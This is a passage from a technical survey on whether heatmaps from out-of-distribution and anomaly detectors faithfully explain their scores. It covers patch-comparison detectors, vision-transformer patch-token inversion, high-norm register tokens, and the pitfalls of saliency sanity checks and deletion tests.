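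Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials in which annotators marked the defective pixels. With a tenth of the memory, PatchCore gave a random defective pixel a higher value than a random normal pixel 98.1% of the time. Large defects dominate this figure because they contain more pixels. PatchCore scored 93.5% on a second measure that accounts for how well the map covers each separate defect.

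Other detectors combine patch scores differently, which changes what their maps can explain. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for tissue scans so large that each contains many kinds of tissue. One version compares every patch with each known diagnosis, averages the scores of the ten best-matching patches for each diagnosis, and rejects the slide if even the highest average is too low. The most unusual patches may therefore have no effect on the decision. A slide with an unknown tumour in one corner would pass if ten other patches closely matched a known diagnosis. A map of the unusual patches would show the tumour clearly but would not explain why the detector accepted the slide.

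In driving, the detector often makes a separate decision for each position in the image instead of one for the whole image, because the car needs to know where an obstacle is. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) applies patch comparison to segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The method stores 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and scores each position in a new image by the average distance from its feature vector to the three nearest stored vectors. The resulting map of scores is the detector's decision.

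The choice of network made a large difference. Galesso and colleagues measured average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over many thresholds. On RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs containing animals and other objects outside the training classes, average precision was 27.8% with a convolutional ResNet and 79.5% with a small vision transformer. For the transformer, they used the keys, vectors that the attention layers use to calculate their weights, because features from inside the attention layers worked better than the layers' outputs. Adding the network's own energy score to the distance raised average precision to 33.6% for the ResNet, but only to 79.8% for the transformer.

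### Sliding a window across the image

Any detector that scores whole images can also score pieces of them. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) does this with Voyager, a detector based on CLIP's vision transformer. Most CLIP detectors compare the class names with the image vector from the last layer. Voyager compares them at every layer, and a small trained network called a router chooses which layers to use for each image. Voyager averages the confidence of the chosen layers, always including the last one, and repeats this with five routers to get the final score.

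The heatmap procedure cuts the image into overlapping squares of 224 by 224 pixels, moving 24 pixels at a time. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels yields 12 columns and 7 rows, or 84 crops. CLIP and the router process each crop as if it were a complete image and give it a confidence $s$. De la Jara and colleagues then compare $s$ with the threshold $\tau$, the confidence that 95% of ID images exceed. With the sign turned round so that high values mean unusual, the crop's value is

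$$\tilde{S} = \frac{\tau - s}{Z},$$

where $Z$ scales the results to lie between −1 and 1. A crop with a value above zero would count as OOD if it were an image of its own. Each pixel receives the average of all the crops that contain it, and a mild blur smooths the result.

This map is made after the decision. Voyager accepts or rejects the photograph in a separate pass over the whole image, without using the crop scores, so the map and the decision can easily disagree. For a detector trained only on dog breeds, a crop of plain grass from the photograph of the fox on the lawn may look highly unusual because it matches no breed, even if the same grass made the full photograph look more familiar. The threshold is another weak point because it comes from the scores of ID images. Many crops of an ordinary dog photograph could fall on the wrong side of it because they show only part of a dog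 or none at all.

The heatmaps also use a slightly different score from the detector in the main ImageNet experiments. In those experiments, De la Jara and colleagues added a term for local patches to each layer's confidence, while the heatmap procedure uses the MCM confidence. The router may choose different layers for a crop than for the whole image.

The maps are also coarse. In the photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a pixel near the centre belongs to 63 or 70 of the 84 crops. A small object affects every crop that contains it, so its influence can spread more than 200 pixels to either side. De la Jara and colleagues present the maps as examples and do not compare them with pixel annotations. Some maps show photographs that two older methods accept and Voyager rejects, which the paper attributes to the older methods relying too heavily on familiar-looking plants and textures. Crop scores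 cannot establish whether this is true. Testing it would require changing the plants in the full photograph and recomputing the full score.

### Class uncertainty at each pixel

A segmentation network provides another kind of local score, because it calculates class probabilities for every pixel. A pixel is suspicious if no known class fits it well. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, use this idea to find obstacles on roads with a large vision transformer. The transformer processes a set of learned vectors, called queries, together with the patch tokens. Each query $q$ proposes a region, with a value $M_q(i,j)$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and gives that region a probability $C_{qk}$ for each class $k$. The local OOD score is

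$$S(i,j) = 1 - \max_k \sum_q C_{qk}\,M_q(i,j).$$

If one query covers a pixel with a value of 0.9 and gives "road" a probability of 0.95, and the other queries contribute nothing there, the pixel's score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145.

Some detectors would apply a threshold to this map and use the result as their final output. LARAD instead uses the map to guide a second stage. It marks every patch whose score exceeds 0.1, which would include the fairly confident road pixel above. A second set of queries, trained to find anomalies, can take information directly only from the marked patches. LARAD also adds features derived from the map to the patch tokens. The trained branch outputs the final mask of anomalous pixels, and it can leave out a region that is bright on the uncertainty map.

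To measure how much the uncertainty map contributes to the final result, Mu and colleagues replaced it with a uniform one. Average precision on RoadAnomaly fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%. The share of normal pixels flagged when the system finds 95% of the anomalous ones rose from 4.0% to 5.6%. (Road researchers also call this FPR95, but they treat the anomalies as the positive class.) The map helps, but most of the performance does not depend on it, so presenting it as the explanation of what LARAD flags would be a mistake.

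The final mask locates objects well on several benchmarks. Its average precision was 96.6% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a road benchmark whose annotations participants cannot see. It was 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contains many very small obstacles, compared with 93.6% for the best competing method. Mu and colleagues show false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, and attribute these errors to textures and layouts absent from the training scenes.

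The final mask is the model's decision for each pixel. It shows where the decision applies, but the evidence for it may come from elsewhere in the image. Attention lets the decision about a bin depend on the road around it, so the mask could cover the bin exactly and still change if the road were repainted.

### Networks trained to output a heatmap

A convolutional network can avoid much of this problem by limiting how far information travels. Each of its outputs depends only on a certain area of the image, its receptive field. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, use this property in Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD). The network has only convolution and pooling layers, and it ends in a small grid of numbers $\phi_j$ instead of a single vector. FCDD turns each number into a local score and adds them up:

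$$A_j = \sqrt{\phi_j^2 + 1} - 1, \qquad S = \sum_j A_j.$$

Training pushes the average of the $A_j$ towards zero for normal images and makes it large for anomalous ones. The anomalous examples can be unrelated photographs. For factory products, whose defects are small, Liznerski and colleagues instead made anomalous examples by scattering coloured blobs over normal images. To display the small grid of $A_j$ at the image's full size, they spread each value over its receptive field, weighted by a bell curve.

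The decision is computed directly from this map, which supports a dependence claim better than any other map in this group. Its values add up to the score, as in the exact split of the Mahalanobis distance, but they are never negative, so unusual regions cannot cancel each other out. Each value also depends only on a known part of the image. If an image scores 12 points and 10 of them come from positions whose receptive fields lie around a scratch, nothing outside those fields contributed to the 10 points. Removing the scratch would not necessarily lower the score by 10, because the repaired surface would have a score of its own. The network can also respond to the wrong property of a region, as Liznerski and colleagues found with watermarks on photographs of horses.

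The explanation is only as local as the receptive field. Liznerski and colleagues compared six networks on MVTec AD. With receptive fields 53 pixels wide, a defective pixel outscored a normal one 88% of the time. With fields that covered the whole image, this fell to 75% and the maps became blobs. On small photographs of everyday objects, however, the size of the receptive field barely affected how well the networks detected anomalous images. A better network, with most of its layers pretrained on ImageNet, reached 92% on the MVTec AD pixel comparison, and adding one annotated example of each type of defect to the training set raised this to 96%.

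The colour scale also affects how readers interpret the map. Liznerski and colleagues base it on a single image in some figures and on a whole collection in others. When it is based on one image, the most unusual region appears red even if the image is normal.

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2023), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also turn a heatmap into a score, but their map has a weaker connection to the image. They train a second network, the decoder, to produce a heatmap from the features and predicted class of an already trained convolutional classifier. For ID images the target heatmap is blank. For OOD images they invent a target by taking a training image from outside the known classes, finding the closest ID image in the predicted class, and subtracting one image from the other pixel by pixel. They measure closeness in the classifier's features, so the two images may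 look quite different. The OOD score is the average strength of the decoder's heatmap, using the strongest colour channel at each pixel.

The method works well as a detector. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it accepted 15.4% of OOD images at the usual threshold, against 36.5% for the best other method compared. But it had the advantage of using 10,000 OOD images for training, which the other methods did not.

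The map completely determines the decision, but it does not show which parts of the image the decision depended on. The decoder works from the classifier's penultimate layer, and in a standard ResNet those features are averages over all positions, so the decoder has to reconstruct the layout. A bright area in the top left of the heatmap may therefore come from something in the bottom right of the photograph. A map whose values add up to the score shows what the decision depended on only if each value also comes from the region where the map displays it.

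The training target is also a problem. If the nearest ID image for the fox on the lawn shows a dog on snow, the two images differ greatly wherever there is grass. A decoder that learned its task perfectly would highlight the lawn, although the fox is the reason to reject the photograph. Hornauer and Belagiannis show three OOD examples, two landscapes and a texture, in which the heatmap responds across the entire picture. They did not compare the heatmaps with marked regions, so they did not measure how well the heatmaps locate anything.

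### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

An image can be anomalous even though every part of it looks normal. For example, if a bag of screws is missing a nut, each remaining nut still looks as it should. Researchers in industrial inspection call this a logical anomaly, and they call defects such as scratches and dents structural anomalies. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes the standard test set, MVTec LOCO, which has 3,644 images and includes both kinds. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCore's AUROC on this test set is 87.7% for structural anomalies and 79.7% for logical ones.

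Logical anomalies in bags of screws are especially hard to detect. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports AUROCs of 55.5% for EfficientAD, a strong general detector, and 56.0% for a method designed for logical anomalies, both close to chance. The paper's own method, which describes an image by how often different kinds of features occur in it, reached 81.1%. A missing nut changes those frequencies, but they describe the whole image, so they don't give a location to highlight.

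A missing label on a bottle has a more definite location, but patch comparison can still miss it. PatchCore compares each patch with the entire memory, so the bare glass where the label should be may closely match glass from elsewhere on a normal bottle. Roth and colleagues contrast PatchCore with an earlier detector, PaDiM, which keeps separate statistics for each position in the image. The bare glass would stand out under PaDiM if every bottle were in the same spot, but position would not help with nuts lying loose in a bag.

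Even the correct map is hard to define in such cases. *PUAD* (2024) calls these anomalies "unpicturable" and explains that the annotations mark every area where the fault could be, because no specific point is wrong. A map shouldn't have to cover all of that area, so *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses a measure that gives full credit once the overlap reaches a set amount. A good score shows that the map marks a place where the fault could be, which is a looser requirement than outlining a scratch.

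Li, Yu and colleagues explain some logical anomalies by counting parts instead. They give a segmentation model the names of the expected parts, such as "screw" and "nut", count the objects it finds, and compare the counts with those in normal images. They give less weight to parts whose numbers vary a lot in normal images. When a label is missing, the system can output "label: 0 vs. 2", which describes the fault better than a highlighted patch of glass would. The count is one of five scores that the detector combines, and removing it lowered the AUROC for logical anomalies from 89.0% to 85.6%. For the bags of screws, the full system reached only 77.2% because their many small, similar parts are hard to count.

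A familiar object can also be dangerous only because of where it is, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane instead of at the roadside. To train LARAD to detect such cases, Mu and colleagues cut familiar objects out of street photographs and placed them on the road, producing over 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. This is only indirect evidence that LARAD recognises familiar objects in the wrong place, because RoadAnomaly mostly tests for objects outside the training classes.

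Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address the problem for everyday objects with a method called CoOD, which uses CLIP's vision transformer. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, for instance the body and handle of a basket. CoOD locates each part with an attribution map, blurs the rest of the image and computes a CLIP vector for the part. The component shift score for class $y$, with its set of parts $\mathcal{P}_y$, is

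$$\text{CSS}_y(x) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp}),$$

where $x_{yp}$ is the image with everything except part $p$ blurred. A bucket gets a low score as a "basket" because its body has the wrong texture.

A cup may pass this test, since it has a body and a handle much like a basket's. CoOD therefore also checks how the parts fit together. It selects a few patches from each part, pairs them with similar patches in a normal training image, and looks for a shift, rotation or stretch that lines up the two sets of positions. If the handle is on the side instead of across the top, the positions still don't line up, and the compositional consistency score falls. CoOD rejects an image if a weighted sum of the two scores is too low. The part scores are thus used in computing the decision, after being multiplied by a class probability from the whole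 image.

Liu, Chang and colleagues tested this on generated pictures of objects with a part attached in an impossible position. CoOD reached an AUROC of 94.2%, while MCM, at 54.5%, was barely better than chance. Some of that gap may come from the style of the generated pictures rather than the arrangement of the parts. A faster version of CoOD, which uses the names of the parts but not their positions, still reached 81.1%. On real photographs from ImageNet classes with similar parts in different arrangements, the full method reached 75.4%, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier detector. At the usual threshold, the full method still accepted two thirds of the OOD photographs.

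## Do a transformer's patch tokens and attention show what it used?

Attention has mixed the patches' information by a vision transformer's last layer, so *SAP-ViT* warns that an influential token may not sit over the part of the image its information came from. But many maps of these models, including the removal map for coal images, assume that each patch token describes what the model found at its position.

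Training does little to keep the patch tokens local. Most classifiers compute their answer from the class token, so the training loss doesn't directly constrain what the patch tokens contain. In these classifiers, the patch tokens that come out of the last layer could contain anything without changing the answer.

### Reading patch tokens with the classifier's head

Patch decoding inspects patch tokens by treating each one as if it were the class token. It applies the classifier's last layer, its head, to every patch token and maps the logit for a class such as "elephant". For CLIP, it instead compares each patch token with the sentence "a photo of an elephant". The technique comes from research on language models and is popular because it needs no gradients. Users generally expect the patches on the elephant to have the highest values.

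Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of pretrained transformers, using photographs in which the object's outline is known. For each photograph they averaged the correct class's value over the patches on the object, $E_{\text{obj}}$, and over the background patches, $E_{\text{bg}}$. They then calculated the share of photographs in which the object came out ahead:

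$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } E_{\text{obj}} > E_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}.$$

They call a model aligned if $A$ is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable if it is in between. For most models they decoded the second-to-last layer, whose patch tokens still influence the class token. Decoding the last layer put all of these models in the same regime.

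The table shows some of their results. The letter in a model's name gives its size (small, base or large) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, and SAM is a training method that favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss.

| Model | Images where the object outscores the background | Regime | Classification accuracy |
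|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | aligned | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | aligned | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | unexplainable | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4% | inverted | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | inverted | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | inverted | not reported |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 classify about equally well but their maps are almost always opposite. In the main comparison, all 26 models trained on images and captions, as CLIP is, were inverted.

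Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the inversion. Unusually long vectors don't explain the low logits of object patches, because DeiT-S/16 favoured the object in just 1.3% of photographs even when they compared only the vectors' directions. The inversion also doesn't depend on CLIP's training loss, which makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. They trained a similar model with a loss that scores each image-caption pair separately, and it favoured the object in only 22.5% of photographs. In a set of 29 CLIP models of different sizes, larger training sets and longer training tended to make the inversion stronger.

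A model can also behave differently for different classes. In its second-to-last layer, DINOv2-L/14 was inverted for animals and unexplainable for everything else, so flipping the colours of its maps would correct only some of them.

### Identical answers with opposite maps

These results don't settle whether an inverted map always indicates a defect that better training would remove. Schaffer and colleagues prove that it doesn't, using a classification task simple enough to solve exactly. Each "image" is a row of $N$ numbers. One of them, at a random position, is the object, and its distribution depends on its class. The others are background noise.

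For class $i$ and position $n$, let $r_{i,n}$ measure how much likelier the number there would be if it were an object of class $i$ than if it were background. Because the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up this evidence over all positions:

$$f_i = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{i,n},$$

where $\beta_i$ is a constant for each class.

A transformer with one attention layer can calculate this exactly. Each patch token starts with its own evidence $r_{i,n}$, while the class token starts with zero. Attention gives every token the same sum $v_i$, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and adds it to what the token already contains. The class token then holds $\alpha v_i$ and a patch token holds $r_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token, $\alpha$ cancels and the result is the optimal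 $f_i$. For a patch token, the same head gives

$$\log\left(\frac{r_{i,n}}{\alpha} + v_i\right) + \beta_i.$$

The patch's own evidence is still divided by $\alpha$, so a negative $\alpha$ reverses its effect on the map.

Suppose the object patch has evidence 8, two background patches have evidence 1 each, and $\beta_i$ is zero. The evidence sums to 10, so the classifier's logit is log 10 for every permitted $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the object patch gets log 18 and each background patch gets log 11, so the map is aligned. With $\alpha = -1$, the object patch gets log 2 and each background patch gets log 9, so the object is the darkest part of the map. With $\alpha = 100$, the values are log 10.08 and log 10.01, so the object hardly stands out.

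Under the theorem, the map is aligned on average for any positive $\alpha$ and inverted on average for any $\alpha$ of −1 or below, provided the object's distribution differs from the background's. The theorem doesn't cover values between −1 and 0, which can require the logarithm of a negative number. The differences between patches shrink towards zero as the magnitude of $\alpha$ grows. The training loss depends only on the class token's logits, so it cannot favour one of these solutions over another.

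Real classifiers have many layers and usually no logarithm in the head. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm keeps the predicted classes and the three regimes, although the probabilities are no longer exact. The proof shows that a perfect classifier can have an inverted map, but we can't use it to predict which regime a real model will fall into.

To study that, they trained small transformers on pictures of random noise with an object patch added. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied much less than the background and inverted when it varied much more. Models trained on pairs, like CLIP, tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when object and background varied about equally. But in one setting, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model.

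### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Attention maps have a related problem. Researchers often map the class token's last-layer attention to each patch to show which parts of the image the model used. In large transformers, these maps tend to have bright spots on plain walls or empty sky. Darcet and colleagues traced the spots to patch tokens with unusually long vectors (high norm). These tokens receive much of the class token's attention, but they have lost most of the detail of their own patch and contain information about the whole image instead.

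In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could label ImageNet images from a single DINOv2 token. Its accuracy was 84.5% with a high-norm token, nearly as high as with the class token (85.6%), and 73.3% with a token from the centre of the picture. A map of class evidence could therefore highlight a blank wall because the wall's token contains information about a dog elsewhere in the photograph.

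In an open version of CLIP, Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer consistently had large activations at these positions. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the new position. They could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart without changing the photograph. Switching the neurons off instead lowered the model's accuracy by about 20%, so the high-norm tokens affect the model's performance even though their positions give little information about the picture.

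*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that the positions are unstable too. It cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, one shifted by one patch, and compared CLIP's attention on the part they shared. Attention on the high-norm tokens moved by about 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for the other patches. The pixels in the shared part were identical, so the change came from the different surroundings and the patches' new positions in the crop.

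The global information gets into the patches partly through attention to the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced this process through the layers of a large DINOv2 model. They selected background patches that received more attention from the class token than any patch on an object. These patches attended unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token's attention began to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20.

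This order alone doesn't prove a cause, so Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from reading the class token. The average norm of the selected patches fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 29% to 12%. But that norm is still more than twice that of ordinary background patches, so reading the class token directly is probably not the only cause.

### Removing the patches that score highest

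If a map shows what the model used, removing the patches that are brightest on the map should hurt the model's predictions more than removing the darkest ones. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, using a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, masked some of the patches in the original image, and ran the model again.

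When Shi and colleagues masked up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when they started with the lowest-scoring patches instead. These results are the opposite of what such a map would suggest. Most of the high scores were in the background, while the object patches that the classifier needed had lower scores.

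Shi and colleagues call the cause lazy aggregation. They think the model learns to spread information about the object into the many background tokens and collect it from there, because the labels describe only the whole image and attention covers all of it. They tested the role of attention by restricting it to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer. The highest-scoring patch then fell inside the object's bounding box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

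The masking experiment shows that the model can do without the pixels under the bright patches, but not that it can do without the tokens at those positions, since it may store the same information elsewhere once the patches are gone.

These findings do not necessarily contradict the 98.4% that Schaffer and colleagues report for a ViT-B/16. They are based on similarity to the class token, while Schaffer and colleagues measured the logit for the correct class. The bounding-box test also depends on the single highest patch, whereas Schaffer and colleagues compared averages. A few extreme background tokens could include the highest patch even if the background scored lower than the object on average.

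### What this means for maps of OOD scores

The studies of patch decoding and masking tested evidence for known classes and did not compute OOD maps, so applying their results to such maps is an inference. If a CLIP detector for dog breeds gave every patch token its own MCM score, and the inversion carried over, the patches on a dog would match the breed names less clearly than the patches on the grass do. The map would then mark the dog as the unusual part of an ordinary dog photograph. The same map might highlight the fox in the photograph of the fox on the lawn, which would look right, but only because the map highlights any object in the foreground.

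The inversion may not fully carry over to MCM, which depends on how close a patch is to each class name relative to the others. If a grass patch is closer than a dog patch to every breed name by the same amount, the two patches get the same score.

The closest direct test comes from factory inspection. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou and colleagues, 2023) mapped defects by comparing CLIP's patch tokens with descriptions of normal and damaged products. On MVTec AD, a random defective pixel outscored a random normal pixel only 22.4% of the time. This is far below chance, though reversing the map would give 77.6%. Cutting the image into tiles and passing each tile through the whole model gave 77.9%. The paper's own method, which does something similar with small windows of patches, reached 85.1%.

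The tiles and windows work better because their scores come from the class token, which CLIP's training matched with text. The sliding-window maps of De la Jara and colleagues should avoid this fault for the same reason. But maps made this way take longer to compute. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, the tile map took about 1.4 seconds per image, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the patch-token map.

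CLIP's patch tokens contain useful local information. When Jeong and colleagues compared them with the patch tokens of one normal image instead of with text, the resulting map reached 94.5%. Galesso and colleagues also got good results by comparing a transformer's local features with stored ones. The risk of inversion comes from applying a text comparison or a classifier's head to tokens that were not trained for it, so an energy map read from the patch tokens of DeiT-S/16 would need checking too. Methods such as AttnLRP trace the class token's output back through the layers, so they do not rely on decoding patch tokens. Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient-based methods.

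### Can the maps be repaired?

The best-known remedy for high-norm tokens is to give the transformer a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, the global information moved from the background patches to the registers. Jiang and colleagues get a similar effect without retraining by shifting the activations of the neurons they identified to one added token. Both methods remove the bright spots from attention maps.

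A cleaner attention map may not be more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, took DINOv2 models with registers and, in the last layer, let the class token attend only to the patches. The output barely changed in the two smaller models but changed a great deal in the two larger ones, because their class token took much of its information from the registers. For one photograph, the output based on patches alone had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the attention layer's normal output, so the two were practically unrelated. The attention map for that photograph looked clean, but it covered only the patches and left out the tokens that determined the result.

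Registers don't reliably fix the other problems either. Shi and colleagues found that a ViT's highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's box in 42.7% of images when the model had no registers and 41.5% when it had them. In Schaffer and colleagues' tests, registers raised the share of aligned images from 75.6% to 96.8% for the largest DINOv2 model, but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% for the next largest.

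For CLIP, several groups have changed the attention calculation instead. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reported that CLIP's maps highlight the background and attributed this to the step that pools the patches into one vector. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues attributed it to self-attention. Attention normally compares each token's query vector with the other tokens' key vectors, then uses the results as weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values. They found that this links patches whose content is unrelated, so they calculate the weights by comparing values with values, which makes each patch attend mainly to itself and to similar patches. *AnomalyCLIP* (2023) uses the same change to make maps of defects.

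Li, Wang and colleagues report that their full method increased the overlap between maps and objects by an average of 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the network. Overlap measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. The method computes the map along a second path through the network, which omits some of the original calculations, and leaves the original path unchanged. If an OOD detector uses the original path, the map describes a calculation that played no part in the decision. Computing the score along the second path as well would avoid this, but the detector's accuracy would then need to be measured again.

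Schaffer and colleagues question whether anything needs repair. They say earlier researchers assumed that patch tokens should be aligned, although nothing in the training of these models requires it. An inverted map may simply be a by-product of the task. Ma and colleagues, however, consider the leak of global information into patches harmful, and blocking it made their models better at finding and outlining objects. The two positions are compatible if what counts as a fault depends on the model's purpose, since inverted patch tokens don't harm a classifier but do harm a system that has to outline objects.

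Schaffer and colleagues recommend checking alignment for each model before relying on its maps. Developers of an OOD detector could do this using photographs of known classes with the objects outlined. But the result may not hold for unfamiliar objects, since DINOv2-L/14 behaved differently for animals than for other things even among known classes.

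## How can one test whether a map is faithful to the score?

A map can highlight the right object even if the OOD score didn't depend on it. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so researchers alter the network or the image and see how the map or the score changes. They developed most of these tests for classifiers, and some give misleading results for OOD scores.

### Randomising the network

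A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. Second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

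Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the first test. Its maps barely changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. In an OOD map, the sign shows whether a region raised or lowered the score. A display that shows only the size of each value would hide the change in signs.

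When an OOD detector uses a distance score, one can also test a map by changing the stored training features, because the score depends on them as well as on the network. Suppose the clinic adds many inked photographs to its reference set and recalculates the mean and covariance, so that ink no longer raises the score. A map that still highlights the ink as strongly as before cannot be explaining the new score. Attention rollout would fail this test because it uses neither the mean nor the covariance.

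Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures confounded the original results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit, so its map can look like the trained network's even if the method is sensitive to the network.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from an untrained one. In one task, each image combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test images may have caused the method's earlier failure. They also suspect that the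 sanity checks are too easy to pass to help in choosing between methods. Their evidence is a set of example maps from a few convolutional networks, and they did not measure how much the maps changed.

A photograph of a single mole on bare skin has the same weakness as the digit. An inked photograph is a better test because the map could highlight either the ink or the mole. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. A perfectly faithful map would still pass if all its signs were reversed.

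### Removing regions and keeping them

A deletion test checks the link between the map and the score more directly. It removes patches in the order the map ranks them, starting with the highest, and recomputes the score each time. Researchers often summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For an OOD score and a single image, this is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(S(x)-S(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

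where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-ranked patches and $L$ is the number of steps. A large value means that removing the highlighted patches lowered the score a lot. A variant starts with the lowest-ranked patches, which should make little difference.

Insertion tests instead add patches to a blank image in order of rank. A sufficiency test keeps only the top patches and checks whether the output stays the same, whereas removing patches tests whether they are necessary. On the metal part with two scratches, either scratch alone is sufficient for the rejection, so neither is necessary.

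In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined whether such tests give consistent results. They used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. Input times gradient ranked first when they replaced deleted pixels with the data set's average colour, but SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked first when they used random colours.

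Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the order of the methods, and the edge detector became one of the two best. Tomsett and colleagues' partial explanation is that if all the pixels along an edge get the same new colour, the edge changes contrast but remains, so the network loses little information.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Agreement between images was at most 0.48, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that every image gives the same ranking. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its map of a particular rejected photograph is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and claim only that these measures can be unreliable.

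### Masking makes an image more unusual

Deletion tests have an additional problem with OOD scores, because covering part of an image with a grey square makes the image more unusual. Suppose a photograph scores 10, the threshold is 6, and one region adds 5 to the score. If a grey mask adds 3 wherever we put it, masking that region lowers the score only to 8, which is still above the threshold, even though the photograph would score 5 without the region's contribution.

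| Change to the photograph | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | rejected |
| Culprit removed without a trace | 10 − 5 = 5 | accepted |
| Grey mask over the culprit | 10 − 5 + 3 = 8 | rejected |
| Grey mask over an innocent region | 10 + 3 = 13 | rejected |

The model would have accepted the photograph without the region that caused the rejection, but masking that region doesn't reverse the decision. Someone who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that the region didn't matter.

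With a classifier, the two effects usually work in the same direction. Removing evidence for "dog" lowers the model's confidence, and the unfamiliar mask may lower it further, which makes the region look more important than it is. With an OOD score, the mask can cancel the effect of removing the region that made the image look unusual. Sufficiency tests have the opposite fault of making every region appear sufficient, because a detector will probably reject an image that is grey except for one patch, whatever that patch contains.

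Comparing the scores after masking different regions helps test a map. Suppose a photograph scores 10, one region contributes 5 of that, and the grey mask itself adds 3 wherever it is placed. Masking that region gives a score of 8, while masking a region that contributes nothing gives 13. The difference is 5, the first region's contribution. This works only if the mask adds the same amount everywhere. If it adds 6 over the first region, where grey stands out against pale skin, and 1 over the second, which is in shadow, both masked photographs score 11 and the test finds no difference.

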